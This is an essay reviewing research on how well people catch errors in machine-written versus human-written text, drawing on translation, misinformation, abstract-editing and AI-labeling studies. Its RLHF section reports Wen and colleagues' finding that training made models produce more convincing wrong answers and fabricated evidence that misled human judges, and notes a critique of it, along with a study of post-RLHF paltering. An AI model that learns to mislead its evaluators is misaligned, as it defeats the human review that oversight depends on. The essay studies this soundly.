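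Human and machine errors also overlap a lot. Wrong names, wrong dates and wrong figures of the right length account for 110 of the newspaper's errors, or 47%, and language models make all of these too.

Lists of language model errors include some kinds that the newspaper list doesn't. *An Empirical Analysis* summarises two such lists from 2024. Li and colleagues divide false statements into wrong entities, wrong relations between entities, incomplete answers, outdated information, overclaiming and unverifiable claims. Mishra and colleagues have a similar list that adds invented things and subjective statements. A newspaper correction usually replaces a wrong word with the right one, but an invented book has no correct version. Readers can't easily tell an invented book from a real but obscure one, so its title may be no more surprising than a real title.

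### The case that machine mistakes are strange

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that machine errors differ from human errors more in their weirdness than in their number or seriousness. In their account, people mostly make mistakes at the edge of what they know. These mistakes come in clusters, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they tend to say so when they don't know a subject. Language models, according to Schneier and Sanders, make mistakes at seemingly random points across all subjects. A model that handles calculus well might also generate the claim that cabbages eat goats, and it presents its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones.

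Schneier and Sanders argue that our methods of checking developed in response to human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterward. Schneier and Sanders also include copy-editing and double-entry bookkeeping among these methods.

Half of this argument implies that machine errors are harder to catch, although it is often taken to mean that they are easy to see. A claim about goat-eating cabbages has a very high surprisal, so anyone who reads it attentively will catch it, but scattered errors make it harder to know where to read attentively. Suppose a report has ten chapters and 20 errors, and an editor catches half the errors on a first reading, then rereads the chapter that looked worst and catches half of those remaining there. If a tired human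 author made 12 of the errors in one chapter, the editor finds 10 on the first reading and 3 more on the second, a hit rate of 65%. If a machine spread them evenly, two to a chapter, the second reading adds only half an error on average, and the hit rate is about 53%. Since the errors are equally visible in both reports, the difference comes entirely from where they are.

The essay relies on examples for its argument and doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Schneier and Sanders also concede that some of the weirdness is more human than it looks. Small changes in a question can greatly change a model's answer, but they also change people's answers to opinion polls.

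They suggest either building new checks suited to machine mistakes or training models to make more human-like mistakes, for example by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. They think existing checks would work better on human-like mistakes. But these mistakes are also closer to what readers expect, so the training could make individual errors harder to notice.

### The case that machine mistakes are plausible

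A language model writes by choosing probable words, which suggests that its errors should be less surprising than a person's. Spinellis (2026) applies this idea to computer programs in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, also without experimental evidence. Spinellis argues that programmers make mistakes in many ways, through slips, overload, overconfidence or a misread specification, and that a reviewer who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing them. A model's code, however, looks plausible even when it is faulty, because the model produced it as a series of likely continuations.

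The reasoning is only partly right. A model that picks each word in proportion to its probability will pick a given 10-bit word about once in 1,024 opportunities, and developers often set models to favour likely words even more strongly. But salience depends on the reader's probabilities, not the model's. An error with a high probability under the model will look fine to a reader who also finds it likely, but it can look bizarre to one who knows something about goats that the model has failed to capture.

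If that is right, Schneier and Sanders are describing the errors of models whose predictions differ from what we expect, while Spinellis is describing those of models whose predictions are close to what we expect. As models improve, their predictions should generally move closer to what a well-informed writer would expect. Bizarre errors should then become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors should look right to the reader.

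### From broken sentences to fluent mistranslations

Specialists judge a machine translation on its fluency (how natural it sounds) and its adequacy (how well it preserves the meaning of the source). A reader can judge fluency from the translation alone but needs the source to judge adequacy.

Older statistical systems pieced translations together from short phrases, and the results were often disjointed. Neural systems, which took over in the second half of the 2010s, produce much smoother sentences. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues give an example from a Chinese text about crows that teach their young. One statistical system produced "parents crow can also teach our kids that the skills that", which is ungrammatical but roughly on topic. A neural system produced "I'm afraid I'm not going to have to go to bed". Martindale and colleagues used automatic measures to estimate how often 36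 systems translating from six languages produced fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. The neural systems consistently made this error more often than the statistical ones, although the rate was under 2% for every system. Training a system on the kind of text it had to translate lowered the rate.

In an earlier pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how such errors affect trust. They showed 89 people five machine translations of news passages, each followed by a human translation. Only the fourth machine translation differed between groups. One group saw a good translation, another a clumsy one, and a third a fluent one with the wrong meaning. The clumsy translation cut the average trust rating for the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation.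 Trust in the misleading translation itself was 3.00 before people saw the human translation and 3.11 afterwards.

These participants may never have realised that the two versions disagreed, since nobody tested whether they had understood the human translation. Each group also saw only one example of its type of error. Still, the study suggests that people react much more readily to bad prose than to a wrong meaning, even when they are also shown the right meaning.

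Fluent errors are not always believable. In *Machine Translation Believability* (2021), Martindale, Duh and Carpuat had professional translators rate neural translations from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. The translators first judged, without seeing the source, whether each translation was likely to have the right meaning, and then checked it against the source. In a talk about film negatives lost in a fire, the speaker explained that the negative of one film, "Sputnik", had survived because it was downtown. A mistranslation that described the film as interactive was believable, while one that began with spaghetti and a Nigerian in the middle of the city was much less so. The translators also rated "we need a human body. we should eat it." as fluent but not believable.

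Overall, 22.2% of the segments were believable but inadequate. These made up 46% of all the inadequate segments, and a reader without the source would have had no strong reason to doubt them. The figures are a poor guide to how often translations are wrong, because "inadequate" here means below that translator's own average, and the researchers picked systems that would produce plenty of poor output.

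Unlike these two studies, *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) counted corrections. It repeated a 2014 experiment with the same source text but used a neural system instead of the older statistical one. Students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural output than students had corrected in the statistical output, although the work seemed about equally demanding. Their finished translations still contained fewer errors because the neural output had fewer to begin with. In a made-up example, correcting 70% of 40 errors leaves 12, while correcting 50% of 16 leaves 8.

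Yamada suggests that the neural system's errors were harder to correct because they were more like human errors. The two groups of students worked years apart, so other differences between them may have contributed. Even so, the share of errors caught in machine text in 2014 would have been a poor guide to the share caught in the newer system's output.

Better systems haven't removed the problem. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) notes that a perfectly fluent translation, including one from a language model, can leave out content, change a name or reverse who did what to whom, and that such errors may show only when someone compares it with the source. Even with the source, people can disagree about what counts as an error. In *Machine translation errors and the translation process* (Carl and Toledo Báez, 2019), eight professional translators marked errors in the same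 Spanish output, and their totals ranged from 40 to 156.

### Training on human approval

Chatbots go through a further stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that could make their errors less noticeable. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters miss certain errors, the reward model will tend to miss them too, so the training does nothing to discourage those errors and may even favour them over errors that people catch.

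Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Half have obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half have subtle errors, which they catch 30% of the time, so the hit rate is 60%. If training leaves the number of wrong answers unchanged but shifts the mix to 10 obvious and 90 subtle, reviewers catch 9 of the obvious errors and 27 of the subtle ones. The hit rate falls to 36%, even though the reviewers are as good as before at catching each kind.

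Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

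The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned to imitate people's judgements of arguments in this task. The other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. For programming, the researchers simulated a hurried human tester in a simple way, by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

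RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted far more of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the rate at which people accept wrong answers. Here it is the miss rate, so the hit rate is 100% minus that figure.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points | Hit rate before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
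| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59.0%, 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 53.3%, 29.8% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 70.4%, 52.1% |

The rises of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the paper's summary are in percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted 59% more of the wrong reading answers and 62% more of the wrong programs.

The comparison used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, which made it fair in one important respect. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests.

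A higher miss rate could also just mean that the judges had become more lenient. The overall error rate helps check this because it also counts correct answers that people rejected. With the task-specific reward, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. If roughly half of the reading answers were right, someone who approved everything would be wrong only about half the time, so leniency can't explain the whole increase. With the general reward, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, which leniency could explain.

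RLHF made errors harder to find in both the arguments and the programs. Before the training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, and its made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated quotations and statistics more convincing. The programs had fewer of the errors that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, but they were harder to follow. People therefore relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

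When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded.

### How far the result holds

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The reward models for the reading task weren't given the passage, so they couldn't check answers against it. The model in training was given only the opening of each passage. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86–88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could learn to write convincing answers but not correct ones.

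They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward, using a newer model and showing the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the predicted ratings rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but still didn't fall as the ratings rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

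Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real raters often lack the time to check long documents. This reply has some merit, but their paper presents the setup as ordinary training and doesn't mention the shortened passages. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human judges, and they didn't rerun the programming or reading task with the task-specific reward. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

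The criticism mostly concerns why the models changed and does not undermine the human measurements. People caught a much smaller share of errors in one set of machine answers than in another, and both sets came from versions of the same small model. It is now doubtful whether ordinary RLHF would produce an effect of that size, or any effect, when a model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

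*Machine Bullshit* (2025) partly supports the broader worry. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators. In a marketplace test, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Vague claims give reviewers less to check than precise ones, so this could plausibly lower hit rates, but the experiment measured the language and didn't test whether people missed more errors.

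### When machine text is unfamiliar

Machine text can reasonably be called unfamiliar when it is a clumsy statistical translation, or when a neural system is working on material unlike its training data. But a current language model writing an ordinary report uses conventional wording, and its wrong names and dates look much like mistakes a journalist might make. The model may still produce an occasional absurdity that no competent person would write. A reviewer could easily catch the absurdity, conclude that machine errors are obvious, and miss a wrong date two lines later.

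The hypothesis therefore needs to specify a system and a kind of error to be testable. The experiments with Yamada's students and Wen and colleagues' judges show how much hit rates can vary within machine text. But neither experiment included human writing, so they can't show whether people would have caught more or fewer of the errors if a person had made them.

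## Reviewers given both human and machine text

A direct comparison requires giving human and machine text to similar reviewers and knowing how many errors each text contains. Few studies do both, and many count only the flags or edits that reviewers make. The two studies that come closest, both on translation, suggest opposite answers.

### Two translations with equally serious errors

Li and Daems used the best-matched texts. Their human and machine translations each contained 8 errors with a total severity of 14. The 16 students were not told whether a translation was human or machine. Eight received the human translation of the literary text and the machine translation of the news text, and the other eight received the reverse.

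Li and Daems scored each student with a formula from an earlier study by Daems and Macken:

revision quality = (severity of errors corrected − severity of errors introduced) ÷ total severity of the original errors

A critical error has a severity of 2 and a minor one 1. A student who corrects three critical errors and one minor one but introduces a new critical error gets (7 − 2)/14, or about 0.36. A perfect reviser gets 1, and someone whose new errors outweigh their corrections in severity gets a negative score.

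| Text | Version | Mean score | Lowest and highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literary | Machine | 0.30 | 0.14 and 0.57 |
| Literary | Human | 0.01 | −0.14 and 0.14 |
| News | Machine | 0.21 | 0.00 and 0.64 |
| News | Human | 0.12 | −0.14 and 0.29 |

The difference for the literary text was very large (p = 0.001). The worst student on the machine version did as well as the best student on the human version. The difference for the news text was smaller and could easily be chance (p = 0.26). All the averages are low, since even 0.30 means a typical student removed a net 4 of the 14 severity points.

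This score gives students credit for errors they fix, not errors they only notice, and deducts points for errors they introduce. Students corrected the fewest errors and introduced the most in the human literary text, and both lowered its score. However, Li and Daems also counted corrections separately, and students corrected more errors in the machine version of both texts.

In the news text, students made more changes to already correct passages in the human version, so a greater willingness to change machine prose doesn't explain the result for that text. It might explain part of the result for the literary text, where they made more needless changes to the machine version.

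The human literary translation misspelled "calendar" as "calender", and only one of the eight students who worked on it noticed. "Calender" is a real word for a machine that presses paper or cloth, so a spell-checker may let it through. The students were also reading a second language. Still, readers tend to miss this kind of slip when they accept a rough match with the word they expect. Li and Daems note that such slips are common in human translations and rare in machine ones.

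The two versions contained different kinds of errors, which may explain the apparent support for the hypothesis so far. The machine version of the literary text had twice as many accuracy errors (those that change the meaning) as the human version. Li and Daems suggest that these are easier to notice than fluency errors. Suppose students correct half of all accuracy errors and a tenth of all fluency errors, whether a human or a machine made them. They would correct 40% of the errors in a text with six accuracy errors and two fluency errors, but only 25% in a text with three accuracy errors and five fluency errors.

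This may also depend on who is checking. The students were native Chinese speakers, so they could easily understand the original but had to judge the English as non-native speakers. A native English speaker with weaker Chinese might well notice awkward phrasing more readily than a wrong meaning.

The students could also often tell whether a person or a machine had translated the literary text. All eight who had the human version guessed correctly, as did six of the eight who had the machine version. The instructions listed the guess before the revision, so the students' beliefs about the source could have affected how they revised. Because their guesses mostly matched the actual source, the experiment can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the students' beliefs about it for this text.

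Li and Daems also compared scores by whether students thought a person or a machine had translated the text, but the groups were tiny. For the human news text, the four students who thought a person had translated it averaged 0.20, and the four who suspected a machine averaged 0.04. For the machine news text, the seven who suspected a machine averaged 0.20, and the one who thought a person had translated it scored 0.29. Li and Daems conclude that students revise news better when they believe a person translated it, but the evidence from the machine text depends on one student's score.

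Even the contrast between literary and news text may not be real. The eight students who revised the machine version of the literary text also revised the human version of the news text. The observed gaps were 0.29 for the literary text and 0.09 for the news text. The same gaps would appear if machine text raised everyone's score by 0.19 for both types of text and these eight students scored 0.10 higher than the other eight because they were better revisers. The researchers balanced the two groups for English proficiency but not for revising skill.

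### Trainees who caught more errors in the human translation

*Comparing L2 translation, translation revision, and post-editing competences in translation trainees* (Robert, Schrijver and Ureel, 2023) measured a true hit rate and got the opposite result. As part of a course exam, eleven master's students in Belgium, mostly trained in the same bachelor's programme, checked two translations from Dutch into French, their second language. One was a published human translation of a newspaper article, with 13 errors planted in the translation. The other came from DeepL and contained 16 errors that the researchers and a professional translator had agreed on. The students knew which translation was human and which was machine-generated.

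| Measure | Human translation | Machine translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors noticed (hit rate) | 66.4% | 48.3% |
| Errors properly corrected | 62.9% | 25.6% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Hit rate per hour of work | 46.8% | 55.3% |

The hit rate includes every error that a student tried to fix, even if the correction was wrong. The 18-point difference was statistically significant. The machine's errors were also much harder to fix. Students correctly fixed about 95% of the errors they noticed in the human translation, but only 53% of those they noticed in the machine translation.

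Students noticed an average of 8.6 errors in the human translation and 7.7 in the machine translation, so a raw count would have shown little of the difference in detection.

The students spent less time on the machine translation partly because they all revised the human translation first in the exam, and took so long that their teacher reminded them they had two more tasks to do. Per hour of work, the hit rate was slightly higher for the machine translation, but not significantly (p = 0.07). Robert and colleagues therefore suggest that revising human translation and revising machine translation draw on the same ability to detect problems.

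Dividing by time isn't a fair correction, though, because people tend to find the easy errors first. Someone who finds 40% of the errors in half an hour has an hourly rate of 80%, but probably wouldn't find 80% in a full hour. Students who spent longer on the machine translation noticed more of its errors (a correlation of 0.67), so more time might have narrowed the gap, but it's unclear whether it would have closed it.

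The kinds of error probably matter more. The planted errors included spelling and grammar mistakes, and DeepL made none of these in its translation. Most of the gap came from language errors, of which reviewers caught 69% in the human translation and 43% in the machine translation. For content errors the rates were 67% and 55%, but this difference wasn't significant and is based on only three planted errors.

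Familiarity may have helped these students catch the planted mistakes. The researchers chose ones that Flemish trainees typically make in French, similar to those the students had practised finding in class. The machine errors weren't familiar in this way, but the researchers left out those they thought students couldn't be expected to fix. If they had included them, the students would probably have caught an even smaller share of the errors in the machine translation.

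In a companion paper, *Measuring translation revision competence and post-editing competence in translation trainees*, Robert, Schrijver and Ureel (2022) scored the same students' work in seven ways, one of which was again Daems and Macken's formula, with severities of up to 3. By that formula, the students averaged 0.52 on the human translation and 0.16 on the machine translation, whereas Li and Daems's students did better on the machine version of both texts. The scoring method therefore doesn't explain why the two experiments conflict. A more likely reason is that one used planted errors that students had practised finding, and the other used an undergraduate's own mistakes.

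The same paper also gives some idea of the harm done by needless changes. Subtracting the errors that students introduced lowers their score by 16 points on the human translation, or about two new errors per student, and by 6 points on the machine translation, or about one per student. But the scores ignore needless changes that did no harm, so they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate or d′.

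### When both texts attract the same number of flags

Professional translators might check machine text differently from students. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, tested ten translators who worked for an insurance company. Each received up to 150 consecutive segments (mostly sentences) of a company document, half translated by a person and half by a machine, randomly mixed. The researchers told them that a machine had translated everything, so different beliefs about the source couldn't affect the comparison.

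The translators corrected spelling and grammar mistakes, and flagged segments with wrong terminology, missing content or typographical problems. Each cell below gives the human figure first and the machine figure second.

| Share of segments | German to English | German to French | German to Italian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong terminology | 5.3%, 10.0% | 11.4%, 16.4% | 7.4%, 7.7% |
| Missing content | 0.7%, 3.3% | 5.9%, 5.0% | 1.6%, 0.4% |
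| Typography | 2.0%, 2.7% | 2.1%, 1.3% | 3.3%, 2.4% |
| Edited at all | 13.3%, 24.7% | 28.3%, 37.8% | 26.6%, 20.2% |

None of the differences in flags was significant. The translators edited significantly more of the machine segments in English and French. In Italian they edited slightly more of the human segments, but that difference could be due to chance.

These are only counts, because nobody established how many errors the segments contained. Fischer and Läubli's reviewers could therefore have caught a larger share of the errors in machine text than in human text, a smaller share, or the same share.

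The numbers are also small. Across all three languages, translators flagged missing content in 19 human and 18 machine segments, out of more than 600 from each source. They flagged terminology in 53 human and 73 machine segments. A rough test on the pooled terminology totals gives a p-value of about 0.07, so a larger study might have found a difference.

Mixing machine and human text can itself create errors. In the French document, the machine had translated the German word for a sole proprietorship as "entreprise individuelle" in three segments, and then a human segment used "raison individuelle". The translator flagged the inconsistency, correctly, because the company's glossary gave "entreprise individuelle". But when a glossary has no entry for a term, whichever version comes second is likely to look wrong. Randomizing the order of segments should spread such flags evenly between the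 sources if the sample is large enough.

Reviewers can also flag human and machine text equally often but be right much more often about one than the other. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, trained crowd workers marked errors in news paragraphs without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. When GPT-3 used the best settings the researchers tried, workers marked its paragraphs about as often as real news, with an average of 2.7 marks per GPT-3 paragraph and 2.9 per human one. These averages count every kind of mark, including those on claims that a reader would have to look up.

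One researcher then checked a sample of 160 marked errors, 80 from each source. After allowing for how common each type of error was, the researchers estimated that 48% of the marked errors in the GPT-3 text were legitimate, compared with 9% in the human text. These estimates are compatible with the high precision mentioned earlier because precision measured agreement with other workers, who can wrongly mark the same error.

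On these estimates, 100 error marks on each kind of text would include 48 real errors in the GPT-3 text and 9 in the human text. Judged by the raw counts alone, the two would seem equally flawed. This problem affects any study that counts marks without checking them. Fischer and Läubli's study could have it too, although professional translators probably make fewer mistaken marks than crowd workers.

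The 48% and 9% are precisions (the share of marks that were legitimate), not hit rates (the share of errors that workers caught), so they don't show that workers were five times better at catching GPT-3's errors either. Suppose the 48 legitimate marks on GPT-3 text and the 9 on human text each refer to a different error. If the GPT-3 text contained 120 errors and the human text 18, the hit rates would be 40% and 50%. If the human text contained 36, its hit rate would be 25%. Nobody counted the errors that workers missed, so the study can't show which text had the higher hit rate.

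The estimates suggest that about 91 in every 100 error marks on the human text were false alarms, compared with 52 on the machine text. Workers asked to find errors apparently kept marking them even when there was little wrong. This conclusion is tentative because it depends on one person's judgement of a small sample. The check also excluded marks on stray links and advertisements, which were more common in the human text.

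These results come from a model that still made fairly obvious mistakes, so the 48% is a poor guide to current models. The share should be lower for models that make fewer errors.

### False claims by people and by models

Hit rates from studies of misinformation go against the hypothesis. In the experiment by Spitale and colleagues, people caught slightly more of the false human tweets than of the false GPT-3 tweets, even though their d′ was slightly higher for the machine tweets. The rates given earlier imply a criterion of about −0.4 for human tweets and −0.1 for machine tweets, so participants were less inclined to call a machine tweet false, whether or not it was.

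But those tweets made different claims. Chen and Shu dealt with this problem in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023) by having language models paraphrase or rewrite false human-written texts. The rewritten versions kept the original meaning but could be harder for people to recognise as false. Automatic detectors also had more trouble with them.

This tests the effect of wording better than the translation experiments do, because the falsehood stays the same and only the prose around it changes. It suggests that a falsehood can be harder to spot in a model's prose than in a person's. Wen and colleagues' finding that training made a model's wrong answers more convincing is consistent with this.

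Chen and Shu measured the share of false texts that people recognised, so their results don't show why the share fell. Readers may have become worse at telling true from false, or just more willing to believe anything written in a polished style. Spitale and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better.

Judging a claim also differs from checking a document. Participants in these studies decided whether a short text was true, often from what they already knew, and didn't have to find the wrong word in it. A reviser who misses "calender" for "calendar" may still be good at rejecting a false claim about vaccines.

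### Edits to scientific abstracts

Some studies measure how much people change a text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had 297 people with a background in computer science edit the abstracts of scientific papers. Each person edited three abstracts, which were either the published originals or versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, with excerpts from the paper shown alongside. Only half of the participants knew who had written the abstracts. To encourage effort, the researchers offered each participant a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their three abstracts, chosen at random.

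The table shows the average edit distance, which is the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the original version into the edited one.

| | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human abstract | 310 | 248 |
| AI abstract | 245 | 211 |

When they didn't know the source, people edited the human abstracts significantly more than the AI abstracts (p = 0.03). They rated the AI abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 compared with 68, and made fewer changes to abstracts they found readable. Disclosure reduced the editing of human abstracts by 62 characters (p = 0.045) and of AI abstracts by 35 characters, which wasn't significant. The gap between human and AI abstracts that remained after disclosure wasn't significant either. The paper concludes that people edited AI abstracts more extensively when they knew the source, but its averages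 show that they edited them less.

People with doctorates were an exception, editing the AI abstracts more than the human ones when the source was hidden. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience with academic writing helps people recognise the peculiarities of AI text. This result best supports the idea that machine prose stands out to people who know human prose well, although it shows only how much they edited, not whether their edits were correct.

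The amount of editing doesn't show how many errors reviewers caught. The researchers hadn't planted any mistakes, and the human abstracts came from papers that had already passed peer review. Edit distance also doesn't reliably show how serious a correction is. Changing "increase" to "decrease" can reverse a finding, but it replaces only two characters. Moving a 60-character phrase within a sentence can add 120 to the edit distance without correcting anything. A reviewer who polishes every sentence will therefore appear to have done far more than one who finds the one wrong result.

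Many of the changes were stylistic. People editing AI abstracts tended to replace abstract nouns with verbs and to connect the sentences better. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had simplified the language of AI abstracts and reorganised human ones. Individual results also varied widely around the averages. For human abstracts with the source hidden, the standard deviation was 353 characters, more than the mean.

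The additional editing of human abstracts had no clear effect on how reviewers received them. Without disclosure, reviewers accepted 73% of the edited human abstracts and 71% of the edited AI abstracts. They compared each abstract with the published original and decided whether it did justice to the research, so acceptance doesn't measure whether errors were removed.

Reviewers accepted 77% of edited AI-written abstracts when the people editing them knew an AI had written them, compared with 71% when they weren't told. The difference may be due to chance (p = 0.08). The people who knew had, if anything, changed the text slightly less, so if the difference is real, knowing the source helped them choose better edits.

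## Reviewers told that a person or a machine was the author

The errors in one text may be harder to find than those in another. Researchers can rule out this difference by giving every reviewer the same text and changing only the stated author.

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's output more than equally good human work, should lead reviewers to flag more in a text labeled as machine-written. It tends to occur when people have a machine's earlier errors in mind or when the task calls for subjective judgement, according to *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, should lead reviewers to flag less.

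Neither tendency implies that reviewers are better or worse at telling flawed text from sound text. Distrust by itself changes only how readily they report errors. It improves their ability to tell the two apart only if it also makes them read more carefully or check places where errors are more likely. An experiment can separate these effects only if it includes both flawed and sound text under each label.

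Readers' guesses about the author can't replace a label. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers made 30 comparisons between a human and a machine translation of the same passage. They couldn't reliably tell which was which, but in 28 of the 30 comparisons they thought the version they preferred was the human one. If they had corrected the translations, they would probably have made more corrections to the ones they believed were machine-made, whether or not they were right.

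### The same arguments under five labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 US adults to judge comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, an error of reasoning that readers can spot without knowing the subject. One comment, for example, argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition.

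Participants read a short introduction to fallacies and then rated 32 comments for logical accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four labels or no label. Every group rated the same comments, all of which people had actually written with some help from AI.

| Label | Rating of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
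| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

A high rating for a fallacious comment suggests that the participant missed the fallacy. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. People who saw the human label rated sound comments only about 0.5 points higher than fallacious ones, while the gap was about 1.3 points among people who saw the AI label. The result held among participants who could later identify their label correctly.

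People who saw the AI label rated fallacious comments slightly higher than people who saw no label. If the AI label had made them more alert, they should have rated those comments lower. The human label raised the rating by almost a full point. This suggests that the human label lowered scrutiny, while the AI label left it roughly the same.

Reading times fit this account. Participants in the two groups whose label put the human first spent about 25 minutes on the comments, while the other groups spent just over 28 minutes, a difference of about six seconds per comment. The faster groups were no less confident in their judgements than the people who saw the AI labels.

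Responses to the mixed labels suggest that readers care most about whose ideas they are reading. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas that a person had refined.

Most human writing isn't labeled as human-written. People who saw no label judged fallacies about as harshly as those who saw the AI label, so adding an AI label to ordinary unlabeled comments might not help readers catch more fallacies. An editor who knows that a particular person wrote an article is more like someone who saw the human label, although the editor also knows much more about the author.

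### Missed fallacies or polite ratings

The ratings also suggest that sensitivity changed, not just the criterion, because people rated only the fallacious comments higher under the human label. If the label had simply made them more generous, they should have rated the sound comments higher too, and an average of 3.84 out of 5 left room for that. Nahar and colleagues didn't calculate d′, but assuming individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, it would be about 0.5 under the human label and 1.3 under the AI label.

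A criterion change could produce similar averages, though, if people notice a fallacy but are reluctant to give a human author the lowest ratings. In the made-up example below, polite raters give a 3 instead of a 1 or a 2. Each row shows 100 ratings.

| Comments and raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallacious, frank raters | 25 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 2.40 |
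| Fallacious, polite raters | 0 | 0 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Sound, frank raters | 2 | 6 | 22 | 46 | 24 | 3.84 |
| Sound, polite raters | 0 | 0 | 30 | 46 | 24 | 3.94 |

Politeness raises the average rating of fallacious comments by 0.85 but that of sound comments by only 0.10, because sound comments seldom get the lowest ratings anyway. Polite raters notice as many fallacies as frank ones.

The full set of ratings could help separate the two explanations. This kind of politeness does not change the number of 4s and 5s, but people who miss a fallacy should give more of them. Nahar and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can check this. For now, the shorter reading times favour the explanation that people missed more fallacies, since there is no obvious reason why politeness would save time.

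The participants also knew they were looking for fallacies, and they found them in half the comments, far more often than they would in most real discussions. The label might matter more or less to people who aren't looking for errors.

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' ratings of logical accuracy did not differ significantly between any two labels, but the models were not consistently better than people at judging the comments. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points above fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points and Claude 0.66 points. People who saw no label had a gap of about 1.44 points, larger than any model's, while people who saw the human label had a smaller gap than all three models. These comparisons are rough, because people and models may use the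 scale differently.

Language models may be less consistent on other tasks. In Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style, the AI judges favoured passages labelled as human-written.

### Labels and perceived accuracy

An AI label made people more doubtful of a news article in a large British experiment. In mid-2024, Wang and colleagues showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For about half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. This group rated the article's accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale than the group that saw no note. The difference was statistically significant but small, about 4% of the scale's range.

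Some participants had first read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. Wang and colleagues expected the explanation to increase the distrust, but it reduced it. Their figures imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and by about 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity with the technology caused part of the distrust. About half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI at the time. If they are right, the effect may be weaker now. That might help explain why Nahar and colleagues, who collected their data in January 2026, found no sign that an AI label reduced trust compared with no label.

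The lower perceived accuracy is best understood as a change in criterion, not as evidence that people found more errors. The researchers hadn't planted any errors in the article, and the note came at the end, so it could change readers' opinion of what they had read but probably not how carefully they had read it. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which people were sceptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or written by people. A reviewer with that attitude would raise more false alarms.

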